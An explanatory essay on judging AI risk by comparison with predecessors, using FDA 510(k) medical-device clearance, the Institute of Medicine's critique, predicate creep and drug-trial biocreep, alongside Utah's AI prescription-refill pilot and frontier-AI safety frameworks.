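# Judging AI risk by comparison with non-AI predecessors, and what medical device clearance shows about the method

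## What it means to judge a new technology by its predecessor

One way to judge a new technology is to ask whether it is more dangerous than its predecessor, meaning the person, tool or process that previously did the job or made the harm possible. A product that injures people can still pass this test if its predecessor injured at least as many, so passing does not show that the product is safe. Since 1976, the United States has applied a version of this test to most medical devices that need review before sale. AI companies and governments now use similar reasoning about AI systems.

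In 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, sell the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns in a metal socket. DePuy did not have to run a clinical trial first; instead, it argued that the hip was substantially equivalent to hips that surgeons already implanted. In 2010 DePuy recalled the ASR XL worldwide because too many patients had needed a second operation to replace it.

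In January 2026 Utah began a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI software questions patients and recommends whether to renew a licensed clinician's prescription. State and federal law do not technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signaled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The software works mainly from a record of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. Critics wanted the state to require the patient's full medical record, including laboratory results and doctors' notes.

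The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It granted that a full record supports a better decision. But pharmacists in most states may already extend some prescriptions on dispensing history alone, telehealth clinicians renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they have never seen, and covering doctors work through queues of refill requests with little individual review. Requiring the full record of Doctronic, the office argued, would impose "a standard not currently met by several conventional channels". The office then conceded that part of this comparison was "not a complete defense". An emergency doctor examines the patient and a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face, while Doctronic's software only exchanges text. Missing information also matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets. The office recommended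 that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records, but not require it.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) compared the software with a different predecessor, a physician who reassesses the patient. In April it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment of dose, side effects and drug interactions. The office was comparing the software with the refill queue. Both predecessors exist, and much of the disagreement is about which one is the right comparison.

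The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined to suspend the pilot because a physician still reviewed every refill in the first phase. That review protects patients, but it also means that the first phase could not show what happens when the software replaces the physician. It could show how often the two agree. Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Slides from the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent evaluation. Agreement also measures how closely the software resembles its predecessor, and is only weak evidence of how patients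 fared. The approach has still spread, and by October 2026 Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, as Bruce reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

### Absolute and marginal risk

The absolute risk of a system or activity is the total harm to expect from it, with no comparison. Marginal risk is a difference:

**marginal risk = risk with the new system − risk at the baseline**

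The baseline is the situation someone compares the new system with. It is often a situation in which the predecessor stays in use.

Driverless cars are a convenient example because people count crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that over about 271 million miles through June 2026, its cars had 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. Those figures imply roughly 58 such crashes for human drivers and 3 for Waymo's cars. If past counts are a fair guide to expected harm, the marginal risk over that distance is minus 55 crashes, and the absolute risk is 3.

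Percentages alone can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk as an amount of harm, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A 5% rise adds 5,000 deaths to a baseline of 100,000, but only 0.5 to a baseline of 10.

The formula also does not specify the baseline, and there are several candidates for AI. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists human performance on the same task, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. The same system can have a large marginal risk compared with human performance and none compared with a competitor's model.

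### Why people compare

The practical reason for comparing a new technology with its predecessor is that absolute risk is hard to estimate. Some industries can do it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing, and the British nuclear rule that a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Nobody has comparable numbers for AI catastrophes. Williams and colleagues point out that such events are rare and depend heavily on context, and that there is little empirical evidence about them.

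A comparison can get around some of this ignorance. The expected harm from some kind of attack is N × p × H, where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and H is the harm when one does. If a new system changes the chance of success from p to p′, the marginal risk is N × H × (p′ − p). An analyst who doesn't know how many people will try, or how much damage a success would do, can still say whether the risk went up or down, because that depends only on p′ and p. To say how much it changed, the analyst needs N and H. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to supply them by first estimating every quantity for a world without language models, from historical frequencies and past cases, and then estimating what the models add.

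The shortcut also assumes that the new system does not change N or H, but in Utah it may. Doctronic said at the start of the pilot that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale, Fortune (2026) reported. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle has since described repeat use as "off the charts". If renewals become easier and people get more of them, the same error rate will produce more errors, but more patients will also receive drugs they need.

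A second reason for comparing is that people already live with the old risks. European transport regulators use a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art. Similar thinking appears in American advice on AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), for example, advises policymakers to focus on risks beyond those society "is accustomed to". But familiarity is weak evidence that a risk is acceptable, since people may put up with it because they judged it worth bearing or because they had no better option.

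Another reason for the comparison is fairness, which reflects a worry about perverse results. If a new product must pass a harder test than a worse old one, the worse one stays in use. The Utah office argued that because researchers associate missed medication with about 125,000 American deaths a year, rejecting a new way to renew prescriptions may also lead to deaths. But that figure covers every reason people miss their medication. Pavelle attributed only about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, which in his account included being unable to afford the medicine. An AI renewal service can remove only part of that friction.

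### The vocabulary of device regulation

Until 1976, the FDA generally did not review medical devices before they went on sale. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) describes the three classes of device created by that year's Medical Device Amendments. Class I devices carry the lowest risk and need only follow the general rules for all devices. Class II devices also need special controls, such as a performance standard or a patient registry. Class III is for devices that sustain life, prevent serious impairment of health or may pose an unreasonable risk of injury, when general rules and special controls cannot give enough assurance.

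A medical device can reach the American market by several routes. Many low-risk devices are exempt from review. The strictest route is premarket approval, in which the manufacturer must show with evidence about the device itself that it is safe and effective. 510(k) clearance relies instead on comparison. The manufacturer names a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and the FDA decides whether the new device is substantially equivalent to it. The two must have the same intended use, and if their technology differs, the manufacturer must provide evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A new kind of device with no predicate automatically falls into Class III, but if its risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can ask for De Novo review, which also requires evidence about the device itself.

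The Institute of Medicine found in 2011 that 67% of devices entering the market were exempt from review, about a third came through 510(k) clearance and 1% came through premarket approval. Most devices that the FDA reviews are therefore judged by comparison with an earlier device.

In a recall, a manufacturer removes or corrects a product that breaks the FDA's rules, usually because it is defective or could harm someone. The device can stay on the market, since a software update or a new warning label can count as a recall. The FDA numbers device classes from least to most risky but recalls from most to least serious, so a Class I recall is the most serious kind, used when there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.

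### The vocabulary of frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Newer models have long since overtaken the examples Bommasani and colleagues gave in March 2025, which included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for which risks it measures in its models and what it will do when those risks rise. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organizations that had published one by October 2025.

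These frameworks use comparison early, to choose which risks to cover. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers frameworks especially valuable where a model creates heightened marginal risk and is more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools". The US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also used the concept when it studied models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. It defined their marginal risk as the risk they add beyond the risk from closed models "or from other technologies more generally", which includes both AI and non-AI baselines.

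### The argument

Stripped of its particulars, the case for the hip and the case for the prescription software have the same form:

1. The predecessor's risk is known.
2. That risk is acceptable.
3. The new system is no riskier in any way that matters.
4. Therefore the new system is acceptable.

If the premises are true, the conclusion is hard to resist, at least where the new system does as much good as the old one, but both premises are open to question. People tend to assume the first because the predecessor is familiar, and it is easy to mistake knowing a practice well for having measured it. The Utah office compared Doctronic with the refill queue while noting that precise national data on how carefully doctors review each renewal are limited. The second premise is doubtful in the same example. The fact that a practice is common does not show that anyone should accept it, let alone copy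 it, and the office also described that workflow as a recognized contributor to medication errors.

Most of the difficulty is in the last words of the third premise. The ASR XL hip implant did the same job as earlier artificial hips, in the same joint, but what mattered was how its particular metal surfaces wore inside the body. A comparison covers only what somebody thought to compare. The office handled this better than most when it listed what a conversation with software leaves out.

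Judging a technology by its predecessor also assumes, usually without saying so, that each accepted system can serve as the baseline for the next. Under the 1976 law, a new medical device had to match one that was on the market when the law took effect, so the baseline was fixed. In 1990 Congress also permitted comparison with later devices, including those that had themselves entered the market by comparison. AI developers can do something similar. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains the release of the company's Inkling models mainly by considering whether they add material risk beyond that of the open-weights models already available. The company treats a favorable answer as only part of the case for release. It also observes that a model it holds back today can become less risky as other models change.

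The arithmetic of repetition is simple. If the original predecessor carries risk R₀ and the successive systems add m₁, m₂ and so on, then after n steps the risk is

**Rₙ = R₀ + m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ**

If no step adds risk, the chain of comparisons can continue indefinitely. But if reviewers allow small increases, or cannot detect them, the total risk can rise well past what they would have accepted at the outset, even though every step passes its test. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that AI models could each look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a "slippery slope".

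Repeating the comparison is much less dangerous if somebody measures how each accepted system performs in use before it becomes the next baseline. Each comparison then starts from a system whose risk has been measured, but the measurement takes time. DePuy's hip had been on sale for about five years before the recall, and other manufacturers did not have to wait that long to name a device as their predicate.

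## The substantial equivalence test and the Institute of Medicine's critique

A manufacturer that wants 510(k) clearance must notify the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling the device. FDA reviewers then work through a series of questions in the order given by the agency's guidance document *The 510(k) Program* (2014). The questions all bear on the argument's third premise, that the new system is no riskier in any way that matters, and none requires the reviewer to find out how dangerous the predicate is.

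### The steps of the test

| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the predicate a legally marketed device? | Go to step 2 | Refusal |
| 2 | Does the new device have the same intended use? | Go to step 3 | Refusal |
| 3 | Does it have the same technology? | Clearance | Go to step 4 |
| 4 | Does the different technology raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? | Refusal | Go to step 5a |
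| 5a | Are there acceptable methods for testing the effects of the difference? | Go to step 5b | Refusal |
| 5b | Do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate? | Clearance | Refusal |

After a refusal at step 1, 2 or 4, the manufacturer has to seek premarket approval or De Novo review instead. If the only problem is that the data are too weak, the manufacturer can submit a new 510(k). The FDA usually asks for the missing data before it refuses. In *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (2014), the lawyer Jeffrey Shapiro describes manufacturers going through the process more than once before they get clearance.

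Step 1 excludes few devices, apart from those that need premarket approval. A predicate can be a device sold before May 28, 1976, a device with its own 510(k) clearance or De Novo authorization, or a device of a type that the FDA has moved out of Class III. It cannot be a device that the FDA removed from the market or that a court found adulterated or misbranded. Other companies can still use a device as a predicate if its manufacturer voluntarily stopped selling it.

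At step 2, the FDA distinguishes a device's intended use, or what it does in general, from its indications, the conditions and patients it is for. Metal plates for fractures in the middle of a long bone and plates for fractures at the ends have different indications but the same intended use, because both hold broken long bones together. A new indication becomes a new intended use when it affects safety or effectiveness in a way that comparison with the predicate cannot settle. In an FDA example that Shapiro recounts, the predicate is a surgical tool for destroying heart tissue. The manufacturer of a new tool claims that it also treats atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, by destroying tissue in a maze-like pattern. Only a study of patients could support that claim, because the predicate's record has no bearing on it.

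The outcome of a comparison can depend on how broadly someone describes the use. Cytori Therapeutics wanted clearance for two devices that extract stem cells from fat, and named predicates that harvest cells from blood and bone marrow. The company described the shared use as deriving cells from tissue. The FDA considered extracting cells from fat a different use, and in 2013 a federal appeals court deferred to the agency. Utah's medical board and its AI office had a similar disagreement about Doctronic, since "renewing a prescription" can mean reassessing a patient or working through a queue. But disputes like Cytori's are unusual. The FDA attributes only about 10% of its refusals to a new intended use.

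New devices are rarely identical to their predicates. At step 3, reviewers look for significant changes in materials, design, energy source or other features. At step 4, they decide whether those changes raise new questions or could only change the answers to questions they would also ask about the predicate. Suppose a manufacturer gives a knee implant a coating that no knee implant has had before. Reviewers would ask whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the implant stays fixed to the bone. They would ask the same about the predicate's coating, so the new implant goes on to step 5. Now suppose the predicate is a device that keeps a patient's airway open from inside the throat, while the new device sits on the outside of the neck and pulls the tissue forward with a vacuum. The vacuum might affect nerves in the neck, which was not a concern with the predicate, so the FDA would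 refuse clearance.

The distinction makes sense, but it lets through more designs than the phrase "different questions" suggests. Every artificial hip raises the question of how its surfaces wear, so a design that wears in an unusual and harmful way doesn't raise a different question. Reviewers have to rely on the data at step 5 to detect the problem.

A written description of the device is usually enough for the first four steps. At step 5 the FDA typically wants performance data, starting with laboratory tests and moving to animal studies if those are not sufficient. Its main device review office asks for clinical data in fewer than 10% of the submissions it handles. The guidance illustrates this step with home blood glucose meters, which have a relatively high error. The manufacturer compares the new meter's readings with those of an accurate laboratory instrument, which shows the FDA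 how accurate the meter is in absolute terms. But to pass, the meter only has to do as well as the predicate did against the same kind of standard.

Few devices fail the test once the FDA reaches a decision, even when they use new technology. The Institute of Medicine reported that about 15% of the Class II and Class III submissions that the FDA decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technology, and that the agency found 99.5% of those substantially equivalent to their predicates. This figure makes the test look easier than it is, because it leaves out manufacturers that gave up before a decision.

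### Split predicates

A manufacturer that can't find one marketed device matching its new one in both use and technology may try to use two, one with the same intended use and another with the same technology but a different intended use. This is called a split predicate. For example, a company that wants to sell a knee implant with a coating that surgeons have used only in hips could cite an uncoated knee implant for the use and a coated hip implant for the coating. Both comparisons would be accurate, but neither device shows that the coating is safe in a knee.

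The FDA holds that split predicates are inconsistent with the law. The new device has to pass the first four steps by comparison with a single predicate. The hip implant in the example can only be a "reference device", which helps the manufacturer choose scientific methods for testing the coating. The FDA had said that it did not intend to change its policy significantly, but Bierman and Buenafe, in *Medical Device Update*, told manufacturers that the guidance contained key changes, including its rejection of split predicates.

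Manufacturers may still cite several predicates if all of them have the same intended use. The FDA's example is a dialysis catheter that combines the external part of one catheter with the internal tip of another. The FDA also allows a monitor that combines several existing ways of measuring vital signs, if they don't interfere with each other. That condition is needed because the predicates are evidence about the parts separately, and a combination can fail in ways that the parts do not.

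### The first predicates

The rule against split predicates improves the comparison, but any comparison still depends on the predicate. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court described where the first predicates came from. Congress passed the 1976 law after a series of injuries. The best-known case was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that went on sale in 1970 and led to serious infections, unintended pregnancies and a few deaths. Congress could not withdraw every existing device while the FDA reviewed them, so it let them stay on the market. It also let other companies sell equivalent devices, so that the companies already selling in 1976 would not have a monopoly. In 1982 the FDA's commissioner called this a "procompetition mechanism" for "me-too versions of pre-1976 devices".

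Congress expected the arrangement to be temporary. The FDA was supposed to review the high-risk devices soon and write performance standards for the moderate-risk ones. According to Shapiro, the agency took 14 years just to sort existing device types into classes, and it issued very few standards. A House committee report cited by the Supreme Court found that nearly 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 Class III devices introduced between 1976 and 1983 had reached the market as substantial equivalents.

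FDA advisory panels considered the risks of each type of device and recommended a class for it. The Institute of Medicine found that neither the panels nor the FDA assessed whether individual devices were safe and effective in patients. Most of the original predicate devices had therefore been on sale for some time without any regulator examining them.

### Medtronic v. Lohr

Lora Lohr depended on a Medtronic pacemaker. The FDA had cleared its lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart, in November 1982, within two months of Medtronic's notification. The pacemaker failed in December 1990, and Lohr needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. When she sued in Florida, Medtronic argued that the FDA's clearance amounted to a federal requirement about the lead's design, which would override her state-law claim.

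The U.S. Supreme Court thought Medtronic was exaggerating the importance of clearance. It quoted the appeals court's remark that the 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety". It also quoted a legal commentator, Adler, who had written that equivalence findings "provide little protection to the public", because a new device that matches a dangerous one may be dangerous too. The Court observed that nobody had ever formally reviewed the lead's design for safety or efficacy under the 1976 law. The FDA's clearance letter had warned Medtronic that the decision did "not in any way denote official FDA approval of your device", and that it would be misleading to suggest otherwise.

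In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result for a device that had gone through premarket approval. The FDA had examined the device itself, and the Court held that patients could not use state law to challenge its safety. Under the two cases, a manufacturer's legal protection depends on whether the FDA reviewed evidence about the device itself or compared it with an earlier device.

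*Lohr* is weaker evidence about today's process than its language suggests. The Court was deciding whether a 1982 clearance blocked a lawsuit. As Shapiro points out, Congress defined substantial equivalence by law in 1990 and confirmed that the FDA could demand clinical data. The Court also contrasted an average of 20 hours for a 510(k) review with 1,200 hours for premarket approval, but those figures came from 1987 testimony. Shapiro calls the 20-hour figure "mythical", since submissions can now contain thousands of pages of data.

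The Court's point about the predicate is harder to answer. A detailed submission may show exactly how safe a new device is, but under an equivalence standard, a device as bad as its predicate still passes. The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that had heard Lohr's case, later wrote that the FDA considers only equivalence to the older device, "regardless of how unsafe or ineffective" that device is.

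### What the Institute of Medicine found

In September 2009 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to examine the 510(k) process. Consumer groups were complaining that the process let unsafe devices through, while manufacturers and some patients complained that it held up useful ones. The FDA asked whether the process optimally protected patients and promoted innovation in support of public health, and if not, what should change.

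The Institute of Medicine committee studied the history of the law, the FDA's rules and how FDA staff applied them, the available information on how cleared devices performed after sale, and device regulation in other countries. It published its report on July 29, 2011. Its main conclusion was that, with some exceptions, the 510(k) process is not meant to determine whether devices are safe and effective. It also concluded that the process could not become such an evaluation as long as the standard was substantial equivalence to any previously cleared device. The exceptions matter because since 1990 the FDA has been able to require evidence of safety and effectiveness when it needs to know whether a change in technology makes a device worse than its predicate.

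The committee's findings count against the first two premises of the four-step argument, though it was not responding to that argument. The first premise is that the predecessor's risk is known. Most predicates are either devices from before 1976, which the FDA never individually assessed, or devices that it cleared by comparison with those. Finding that a new device is as safe as its predicate doesn't show how safe the predicate is. If nobody measured the risk of the original device, later comparisons don't reveal it, and small differences can accumulate from one device to the next.

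If the FDA had tracked how devices performed in patients after sale, it might have had a good measure of the risk of an unreviewed predicate from 1976 by 2011. But the committee found that the FDA's surveillance often produced too little information about harm or lack of effectiveness to be useful. Private registries covered only some types of device and recorded data inconsistently. Manufacturers' fees to the FDA could fund only review before sale. The agency's data systems also did not let it trace the history of its own 510(k) decisions, so it had no systematic way to find the devices that descended from a bad predicate.

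The second premise is that the predecessor's risk is acceptable, but a device's presence on the market did not show that anyone had judged its risk acceptable. Congress left the old devices on sale because it could not remove them all, and it allowed equivalent new devices for the sake of competition. The advisory panels came closest to judging acceptability when they put many device types in Class II, on the understanding that special controls would keep their risks in check. But the Institute of Medicine found that the FDA had issued no performance standards or special controls for the vast majority of Class II types, so it had never met the condition the panels relied on for those devices.

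A predicate can also remain legally acceptable after people learn that it is bad. Each clearance binds the FDA in later decisions until the agency rescinds it or gets the device off the market. The committee found that the FDA sparingly used its powers to act against marketed devices. The committee could not determine why, because the procedural requirements did not seem to explain the agency's reluctance.

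### What the committee did not say

The committee claimed that the available information could not support confident conclusions either way about whether cleared devices were safe and effective. It wrote that it was not suggesting that "all, many, or even any" of the cleared devices on the market were unsafe or ineffective, and it did not believe there was a public-health crisis. It considered recall data a poor measure of safety and did not think press reports about particular devices showed much about the whole program.

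It also acknowledged that although the old devices had never been systematically reviewed, their continued use in clinical practice gave "at least a level of confidence" in them. This partly supports the first premise, but how much depends on the kind of harm. Doctors will notice a device that breaks during surgery, but one that slightly raises the rate of a common complication could stay in use for decades without anyone making the connection, unless somebody is collecting the data.

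Some of the report's supporters went further than the committee had. In *DeLauro to FDA* (2011), released on the day the report was published, Representative Rosa DeLauro urged the FDA to consider the findings, under a headline that called the 510(k) process "unsafe". The statement quotes the committee's conclusion, which was instead that the process is generally not intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness.

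The committee concluded that there was no information to show whether the process helped or hindered innovation. Earlier studies had used the speed of review as a measure, but the committee was looking for changes that improved health care, and a fast review does not show that a device will improve care.

### The recommendation to replace the process

The committee recommended that Congress eventually replace the 510(k) process for Class II devices. The new system would combine review before sale with monitoring afterward and give a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness throughout a device's life. The committee did not design this system, because it believed nobody yet had the information needed. It wanted the FDA to gather that information first and advised against spending more of the agency's scarce resources on improving the 510(k) process.

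The committee's other recommendations were more immediate. It said the FDA should develop a strategy for collecting and acting on data about devices in use, find out what was limiting its powers to act against marketed devices, and test a modified version of De Novo review as a possible replacement for 510(k) clearance. The committee also asked for a program to track and improve the FDA's decisions, a study of how regulation affects innovation, and procedures to ensure the safety of software in devices. It urged the agency to deal with 25 types of Class III device that were still reaching the market through 510(k) clearance, an arrangement Congress had intended to be temporary 35 years earlier.

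The committee objected to a law under which equivalence alone decides whether a device is cleared, not to all comparison. It suggested that the replacement system might include the performance of comparable devices in the evidence for a new one. It also noted that other countries with large device markets did not use substantial equivalence as their standard for approval. This shows that alternatives are workable, but it does not show that patients in those countries are safer.

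In written testimony to the Senate in November 2011, the committee's chair, David Challoner, added that no system of premarket review could guarantee that every new device would be completely safe. The Institute of Medicine therefore placed much of its emphasis on what happens after a device reaches the market. Its position was also less demanding than critics sometimes assumed, since a system with good monitoring could accept more uncertainty at the start.

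### The replies

The FDA had commissioned the report, but it rejected the central recommendation on the day the report came out. "FDA believes that the 510(k) process should not be eliminated," Jeffrey Shuren, the head of its device center, said in a press release. The FDA (2011) promised to take public comments and hold a meeting, and Shuren noted that many of the findings matched changes the agency was already making. He also said that American devices had "a strong track record of safety and effectiveness". The press release included no data to support this claim, although the committee's main complaint was that nobody had the data to establish such a record.

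Most of the device industry also condemned the Institute of Medicine's conclusions, according to *The Institute of Medicine Report on the FDA 510(k) Device Clearance Process* (2011), a note from the law firm Arnold & Porter to its clients. California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process* reported that the Advanced Medical Technology Association, a trade group, rejected the report.

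Shapiro gave a fuller reply three years later, with two objections to the report itself. The first was that the committee had relied on *Lohr* and old FDA statements to describe an obsolete process. Every modern review, he argued, evaluates safety and effectiveness. The FDA's 2014 guidance partly supports him. In it the agency maintains that principles of safety and effectiveness underlie every equivalence decision, and that it needs more evidence the more a new device differs from its predecessor in ways that matter for safety. But the committee knew about the 1990 law and discussed it at length. Its conclusion was about the standard a device has to meet, which is still equivalence.

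His second objection was that the committee's worry was theoretical. By 2014, the types of device on sale in 1976 had been in clinical use for another 38 years, and manufacturers had been reporting injuries and recalls to the FDA for decades. If unsafe Class II devices were causing a public-health crisis, Shapiro argued, the FDA and the people using the devices would know. This is a good argument against a crisis, which the committee had also ruled out. It is much weaker against the finding that surveillance was too poor to show how safe particular devices were, because it depends on that surveillance working.

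Shapiro's positive case for comparison is stronger. Most moderate-risk devices develop through small improvements. If a company adds a feature to a familiar device, it makes sense to test the feature and its effects instead of proving everything again. This works, he argued, because the elements of safety can usually be separated. A reviewer can check whether the materials irritate the body, the electrical parts are safe, the mechanism holds up and the device is sterile, then combine the results with tests of the whole device.

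He also pointed out that reviewing a device on its own evidence is difficult. Without a comparator, the FDA and the manufacturer have to agree on what counts as safe enough, and that negotiation can take up much of a premarket approval review. The FDA generally cannot use the data from one company's premarket approval to assess another company's device without permission, so each applicant starts from the beginning. Under 510(k), a manufacturer can use earlier clearances to predict what the FDA will want. In fiscal year 2013 the FDA issued 2,895 clearances and 44 premarket approvals, so requiring full review for every device would have increased the agency's most demanding work many times over.

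Shapiro responded to the worry that bad predicates stay in the system by saying that reviewers routinely ask for data on problems seen with earlier devices of the same type. The FDA can also move a whole type into Class III, as it proposed in 2014 for surgical mesh used to repair pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina. It had rescinded about 100 clearances over the life of the program, mostly by agreement with the manufacturer, although Shapiro acknowledged some uncertainty about its power to impose a rescission. These measures do correct problems, but only after someone notices them.

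Both sides agree that the advisory panels reviewed types of device without considering specific devices in detail. Shapiro thinks this was enough, because the law defines a Class II type as one for which the general rules and special controls provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and a device of that type shares in that assurance. The FDA reasons similarly when it relies, in part, on its earlier determination about the predicate.

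That inference is reasonable if the devices within a type are alike in the ways that make them dangerous, and risky if the danger comes from details of design. It also depends on the special controls being adequate. Shapiro himself describes the performance standards Congress wanted as an unworkable failure, and reports that the main special control in use is guidance about what to put in a 510(k) submission. The reasoning is then close to circular, because the special controls that are supposed to make the type safe, and therefore the comparison trustworthy, are largely advice on how to make the comparison.

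### What changed after 2011

Congress kept the process and made several smaller changes in the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012. Manufacturers of new kinds of device could now request De Novo review without first submitting a 510(k) and having it refused. The FDA could move a type of device to another class by issuing an order, which is quicker than writing a regulation. Congress also told the FDA to request only the minimum information needed to decide whether a device with different technology was equivalent, and specified that this did not alter the standard for equivalence. This limit on information moved the law away from what the committee had wanted.

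The FDA focused on clarifying the existing test. It published draft guidance in December 2011 and the final version in 2014, including the position on split predicates. The agency had planned to finish with all 25 types of leftover Class III devices by the end of 2012, but Shapiro counted about two dozen still eligible for 510(k) clearance in 2014, including one kind of metal-on-metal hip.

In a later safety action plan, the FDA committed to "strengthen and modernize" the program. As part of this effort, it drafted guidance on when a 510(k) submission needs clinical data. In another draft, it stressed that it was not proposing to change how it evaluates substantial equivalence.

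Substantial equivalence is still the legal test in 2026, but requirements for some old devices are getting lighter. *FDA to exempt five more unclassified devices from premarket notification*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports that the agency intends to drop the 510(k) requirement for certain device types that date from before 1976 and have still not been classified. Officials and manufacturers have also agreed on terms for the next five years of industry fees. The agreement aims to make review more consistent, not faster, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*.

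In 2011, the Institute of Medicine named software and medical robotics among the technologies that needed detailed thought in designing a replacement for the 510(k) process. The FDA now plans to prioritize AI and surgical robots in its new guidance for fiscal year 2027, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

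## Predicate creep: how small differences add up

Reviewers normally compare a new device with its predicate, not with the first device in the chain. This can lead to predicate creep: each new device is close to the one before it, but after enough clearances the latest may have little in common with the original. *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010) lists predicate creep as one of eight weaknesses in the American review of devices.

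### Why resemblance does not carry along a chain

If A is at least as tall as B, and B is at least as tall as C, then A is at least as tall as C. "Similar enough" does not work this way, because small differences can add up. Someone who cannot feel a difference of one degree will think a room at 20°C is as warm as one at 21°C, and one at 21°C as warm as one at 22°C, but may still notice the difference between 20°C and 22°C.

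If reviewers could apply the legal standard, "as safe and effective", exactly, no device could be more dangerous than the first one in its chain. But no test detects every difference, so reviewers can only establish something closer to "not noticeably worse".

Over several clearances, the use and technology of the devices can also change so much that the original device's record is no longer relevant to the newest one. The arithmetic below covers only the amount of risk, because it needs a single measure, such as a complication rate, that applies to every device in the chain.

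### How far risk can drift

The risk at the end of a chain is the original device's risk, R₀, plus whatever each later device added. If each device may add at most a margin d, then after n generations:

**Rₙ ≤ R₀ + n × d**

If reviewers compared every device with the original instead, the limit would be R₀ + d, however many generations passed.

If an implant causes complications in 2% of patients, and each new version's rate can be up to half a percentage point higher than its predecessor's, the rate could reach 7% after ten generations (2 + 10 × 0.5). If every version were compared with the original implant instead, the rate could reach only 2.5%.

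Device law does not set a value for d. In practice, d is roughly the largest difference that the evidence could miss, which can be large for uncommon complications. By the usual statistical formula, a trial would need about 14,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the complication rate from 2% to 2.5%, but only about 270 in each group for a rise from 2% to 7%. Ten manufacturers in a row could therefore each add a difference that is impractical to detect, even though a modest trial against the original device would reveal the total. But the original may no longer be on sale by then, and nobody is required to run that trial.

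### The same drift in drug trials

Statisticians have studied this problem more closely for drugs than for devices. When an effective drug exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so researchers compare the new drug with the existing one. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new drug is worse by more than a set amount, the non-inferiority margin. Some loss of effectiveness can be acceptable if the new drug has fewer side effects or is easier to take.

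Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, describe how a series of non-inferiority trials can go wrong. Drug A beats a placebo, a later trial finds drug B non-inferior to A, and another finds drug C non-inferior to B. If the margins are too wide, C may be less effective than the placebo. Statisticians call this biocreep, and Schumi and Wittes give "technocreep" as the name for devices. Suppose A cures 80% of patients, a placebo cures 60% and the margin is 10 points. B could then cure 70% and C only 60%, the same as the placebo.

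Researchers can instead set the margin as a share of the comparator's benefit. If every new drug must keep at least half of that benefit, no drug in the chain can be worse than a placebo. But the losses can compound, so after three generations only an eighth of the original benefit may remain.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, ran simulations to see how often biocreep would happen. Each simulated series had 11 trials. The first tested a drug against a placebo, and the other ten each tested a new drug against an approved one. The first drug worked well, since patients on the placebo had the bad outcome at 1.5 times the rate of patients taking the drug. The new drugs varied in quality, and each had to show that it kept at least half of the approved drug's benefit. They ran 1,000 series for each set of assumptions and counted how many led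 to the approval of a drug that was harmful or had almost no effect. The table gives the highest rates they found under each condition.

| Condition | Series approving an ineffective drug | Series approving a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| The share of patients who can benefit falls steadily | 16.3% | 4.9% |
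| The share falls steadily, and analysts ignore uncertainty about the comparator | 48% | 36% |

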